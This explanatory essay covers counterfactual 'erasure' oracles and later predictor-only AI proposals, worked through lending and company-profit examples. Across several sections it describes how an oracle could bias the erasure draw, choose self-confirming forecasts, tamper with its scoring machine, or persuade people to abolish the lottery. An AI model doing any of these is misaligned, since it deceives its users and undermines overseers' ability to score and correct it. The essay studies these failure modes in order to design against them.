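Designers could also make an oracle harmless by always shutting it down before anyone reads its answer and never scoring it. This would remove its incentive to manipulate people, but also its incentive to answer correctly. The lottery restores the incentive to answer correctly by scoring only the answers that nobody reads.

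### Why an honest answer scores best

Let F be the outcome, o the oracle's answer and S(F, o) the score. I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), so

expected reward = (chance of erasure) × (expected value of S(F, o) given erasure).

A lottery decides whether an answer is erased, so the chance of erasure is the same for every answer. If the answer is erased, nobody has read it, so it can't change what people do or what happens to F. It can then affect the score only by how close it is to F, so under a proper scoring rule the best answer is the expected value of F given erasure. For a yes-or-no question, that is the probability of a yes given erasure.

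Suppose a lender leaves each forecast unread with probability 0.01, makes the loan whenever it does so, and scores only those unread forecasts. If an oracle assigns an applicant a 0.7 chance of repaying, its expected Brier loss is 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021 if it reports 0.7, and 0.0025 if it reports 0.5 or 0.9. The difference is small because the lender scores so few forecasts, but multiplying every score by 100 restores it to its usual size.

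In ordinary lending, I is 1 only if the lender approves the loan, so a report of 0.5 is never scored. Under the lottery, the same report doesn't change the 1 percent chance of being scored, and it makes the expected score worse.

### The default action still decides which outcomes exist

After an erasure, the decision-maker has no forecast and takes its default action. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that answers to a question such as whether a medical treatment will work are useful only if someone tries the treatment when an erasure occurs. If the hospital withholds it by default, there is no outcome to score the forecast against.

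Suppose a lender requests predictions for 100,000 loan applicants and erases 1 percent of the predictions unread. Its loan officers decide those 1,000 cases and approve 30 percent. The lender therefore observes only 300 outcomes, and these are selective labels because the officers chose who received loans.

A score-seeking oracle will fit its forecasts to that selection. In the earlier example, 100 applicants have identical files and the loan officer lends only to the well-organised ones. The best-scoring forecast would again be 0.8, although only half of all the applicants would repay. If the oracle knows that the officers would certainly refuse an applicant, every answer about that applicant gets the same score, so the oracle has no reason to be honest.

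The lender can fill the gap by approving 10 percent of the 700 refused applicants at random.

| Erased cases | Number | Outcomes | Weight on each outcome | Repaid (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the officers | 300 | 300 | 1 | 270 |
| Refused, then approved at random | 70 | 70 | 10 | 28 |
| Refused | 630 | none | none | unknown |

With the weights, the repayment rate is (270 + 280) / 1,000, or 55 percent, with a standard error of about 4 points. Without them, it would be 298 out of 370, or 81 percent. The lender has to use the same weights in the oracle's score, because otherwise the best-scoring forecasts would still describe a pool with too many applicants the officers favoured. At the payoffs used earlier, the 70 random loans cost the lender 35. The lender also decides 1,000 applications without a forecast.

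The lender doesn't need erasure if missing outcomes are its only problem. Random approval with weighted scores removes the gain from provoking a refusal, as it does in decision markets, and still lets the lender read every forecast. Erasure helps when the forecast can also change the outcome, for instance if the lender uses it to set the interest rate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a form of random approval for their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle. This oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. If the question is which research project to fund, they would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle based on how much better its choice turned out.

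### A forecast for a world without the forecast

The oracle's best answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, but people read 99 answers out of 100. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the difference with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies' profits are 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers read it, each company earns 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of the profit the oracle predicted.

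Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read the oracle's forecast. If the oracle is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads, its best answer is 6. When people do read that forecast, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. If the oracle were scored on published forecasts instead, it could be exactly right by predicting 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, only on the erased questions. Its error fell to zero on those questions but not on the published forecasts. By their formula, even a perfect counterfactual oracle would underestimate the best company's published profit by 7.5.

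This seems to be the only published implementation of the erasure lottery, and it is more a demonstration than a test. The program supplied a profit after every erasure, so no outcomes were missing, and the network could not influence the draw.

The mismatch matters less when reading a forecast is unlikely to change the outcome. A lender that offers every borrower the same terms wants to know whether an applicant would repay a loan, and the answer is probably the same whether or not the lender has read a forecast. But a founder who asks whether her company will succeed may work harder or give up because of the answer, and her investors may put in more money or pull out.

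### When the oracle can influence the draw

The argument for honesty fails if the answer affects the chance of erasure. This could happen if staff rescue answers that look urgent, or if a computer bases the draw on when the answer arrives and the oracle can delay its answer. Suppose again that the oracle's probability is 0.7 and that it scores 0 if people read its answer. The table compares an honest report with a report of 0.5 that changes the chance of erasure.

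| Report | Chance of erasure | Expected penalty (Brier loss) | Expected reward (1 minus twice the Brier loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1% | 0.0021 | 0.0058 |
| 0.5, which makes erasure rarer | 0.5% | 0.00125 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5, which makes erasure commoner | 2% | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |

The oracle gains by making erasure less common if the scores are penalties, and more common if they are rewards. The incentive under penalties is the same one that leads a forecaster to provoke refusals.

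Armstrong and O'Rourke mention two scoring formulas, −(F − o)² and 2oF − o², that differ only by a term the oracle can't influence. An honest oracle with a belief of 0.7 expects a score of −0.21 from an erasure under the first formula and +0.49 under the second.

A fixed reward for each read answer, like the one for refusals, doesn't solve this. The oracle is indifferent to the draw only when the reward equals the score it expects after an erasure. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, this is true for at most two beliefs.

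The design therefore needs all of the following:

- The chance of erasure doesn't depend on the answer.
- After an erasure, the outcome doesn't depend on the answer.
- After an erasure, the chance that someone records the outcome doesn't depend on the answer.
- The oracle can't tell beforehand whether people will read the answer.

The last condition matters because the oracle earns 0 for every answer that people read. If it could recognise those answers, it would have no incentive to be honest in the only answers that people use.

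### Asking again after an erasure

A user whose answer disappears will want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle may anticipate it. Suppose the user asks about the company that would earn 6, and will turn to a second oracle if the first answer disappears. The second oracle says 6, investors read this, and the company earns 7.8. The first oracle's score then depends on how close it came to 7.8, so it answers 7.8. If there is also a third oracle in reserve, the first one answers 8.88. If the user is prepared to go on asking until an answer gets through, the best answer is 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that erasure was supposed to prevent. (These figures ignore the small chance that a later answer disappears too, except in the last case, where it makes no difference.)

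In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect people to break the rule in practice, perhaps by rephrasing the question. They add that answers to related questions can reveal what an erased answer contained. But Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows one draw to cover several questions, so a user could group related questions and have the system erase all the answers or none.

Another possible fix is to have the oracle assume that every later answer will also be erased. But with a 1 percent erasure rate, three erasures in a row happen once in a million times, so there would be almost no data on such cases. The oracle would also be describing a strange world where someone keeps asking an important question and never gets an answer.

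### Other oracles whose answers people still read

Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its own forecast but people see the other oracle's. The two oracles can settle only on self-confirming forecasts. If investors respond to either oracle's forecast as they did in the experiment with 26 companies, both oracles will predict 10.5 for the company that would have earned 6.

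The two firms could share a single draw that hides both answers. With separate draws at 1 percent, both answers would be hidden in only 1 case in 10,000, or about 10 of the 100,000 questions. But competing firms might not agree to share a draw, and a shared draw wouldn't hide the forecasts of human analysts. Erasure works best without a rival predictor, which Hudson's zero-sum scoring requires.

Rubi and Johannes also consider asking what would happen in a world where oracles can't exist. This would prevent such interactions, but nobody can create that world at random to collect training data from it. Some answers would also be of little use, such as advice on AI policy from a world without AI. Rubi and Johannes suggest instead imagining that a simple, fixed predictor replaces the oracle, which keeps the imagined world closer to the real one.

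### Erasure as ordinary supervised learning

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that in machine learning terms, an erasure just means that the system has selected the current question for training. The system learns by comparing its answers with outcomes that those answers didn't influence, and it keeps learning during use so that it can adjust when conditions change.

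Christiano had already described much the same procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. People often label only a small random part of their data because labels are expensive. If they choose the cases after the system has answered, and the system can't predict the choice, the cases used for training can't differ noticeably from the rest. A system that behaves well on the training cases must then behave well on the others too. Christiano expects less demanding methods to suffice in most real applications and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random draw.

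This reading helps answer the complaint that erasure provides too little data. Rubi and Johannes call the method expensive and slow, and in the lending example it yields 370 outcomes from 100,000 questions, some of them only after a loan ends. Developers could train the system on existing records first and use the erased cases to correct it later. They could also train without the answers that were read, since giving them all a reward of 0, good or bad, might confuse a system that learns by trial and error. But existing records often have selective labels, so the 70 random approvals may have to correct a large initial error.

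In the discussion under Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the scoring system is a physical machine, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Dai replied that the risk should be much smaller if the machine only stores the answer and measures its distance from an independently obtained outcome. But Dai conceded that one trained system might aim to be close to the real outcome while another might aim to make the machine register a low loss. The two would behave identically until tampering became possible, so researchers couldn't tell them apart by their scores and would have to look at how the systems work inside.

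The discussion also covered systems that try to do well on later questions. Such a system could use the answers that people read to persuade them to abolish the lottery, after which a penalty rule would never take another point from it. One commenter described a training method that would encourage this by scrambling the system's parameters whenever it fails on a question and leaving them alone whenever it succeeds. Over a long enough time, the surviving systems would be those that had arranged to succeed on future questions. Christiano answered that most current methods are known to optimise performance within a single question or episode, at least roughly. Another participant replied that training might still produce a system that tries to do well on later episodes, if that is a simpler kind of system to find.

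Dai lists further problems that the lottery doesn't address. For example, a hostile group might one day control the outcomes used for scoring, and a system that foresees this could start giving answers that suit the group. Dai therefore thinks it is misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call the design safe.

### A version without a reward function

Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward, and Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that it doesn't. The system receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Each erasure adds a special message to the series. To answer a question, the system predicts the next observation as if that message had just appeared, even though people will usually read the prediction.

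The design still requires that nothing leaks, meaning that the probability of each possible observation, given the history and the erasure message, is the same whatever the system predicted. If the system receives no explicit message but has a causal model of the world, it can work out what would follow from an erasure.

One advantage is that users can ask for the prediction with and without the erasure message. For the company in the earlier example, the answers would be 6 and 10.5, and the gap indicates how far the forecast could influence its own outcome. A pure sequence predictor also has no incentive to make erasure rarer, because it is not optimizing a score. But it predicts observations. If the lender refuses an applicant by default, the next observation is an empty repayment record, which the system could predict perfectly without estimating whether the applicant would have repaid.

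### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers propose AI systems that predict without pursuing goals, and they treat the erasure idea differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the research on oracles when introducing one such system, Scientist AI. It warns that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose among self-confirming forecasts, like those in the bank-run example. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation developing the system, gives the example of someone who plays for Brazil in the World Cup while trying to make a prediction.

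Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, adapt the counterfactual oracle for training. They ask the system how likely an event would be if the system gave the answer q, for various values of q, instead of hiding answers. They say that ensuring accurate evaluations of these questions is an open problem. In lending, nobody could check the evaluation against repayment records for any q below the approval threshold, because the loan would be refused.

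In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further and remove all feedback from deployment. They train the predictor on a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after it answers a question may reward it, penalise it or influence which version the developers keep. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new training run. The predictor gains nothing by preventing an outcome, because it is never scored on the answers it gives in deployment.

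The fixed data can still have selective labels. Bengio and colleagues include variables that represent which facts the data collectors observed, so their ideal predictor could in principle account for selection. But a lender's records are compatible with a wide range of repayment rates among refused applicants, and within that range the prediction would depend on prior assumptions. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks actions whose predicted probability of harm is too high. If it blocks a harmless action, nobody sees that the action would have been harmless, so the next training run has no record of the mistake.

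Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, rejects the counterfactual question of what would happen if nobody read the answer. The user already knows that someone will read it, so an answer that assumes otherwise describes the wrong world. But when several numbers would each come true if reported, an oracle that has to pick one is deciding the user's future, so Heitzig would have it report a set of values instead. The set should contain exactly the values that could occur if people read it, or narrowed it to a part and acted on that part. A fixed rule selects the smallest such set, which leaves the oracle no choice over what to report.

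If the answer has to be an interval, then under mild assumptions it runs from what would happen without any answer to the self-confirming forecast that people would reach from there by repeatedly updating. For the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the interval is 6 to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's answer is one end of the interval. To calculate the interval, the system must know how people would react to reports it never makes. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate these reactions, since outcomes are observed only for the report actually made. Occasional erasures would supply data for one missing case, in which the oracle says nothing.
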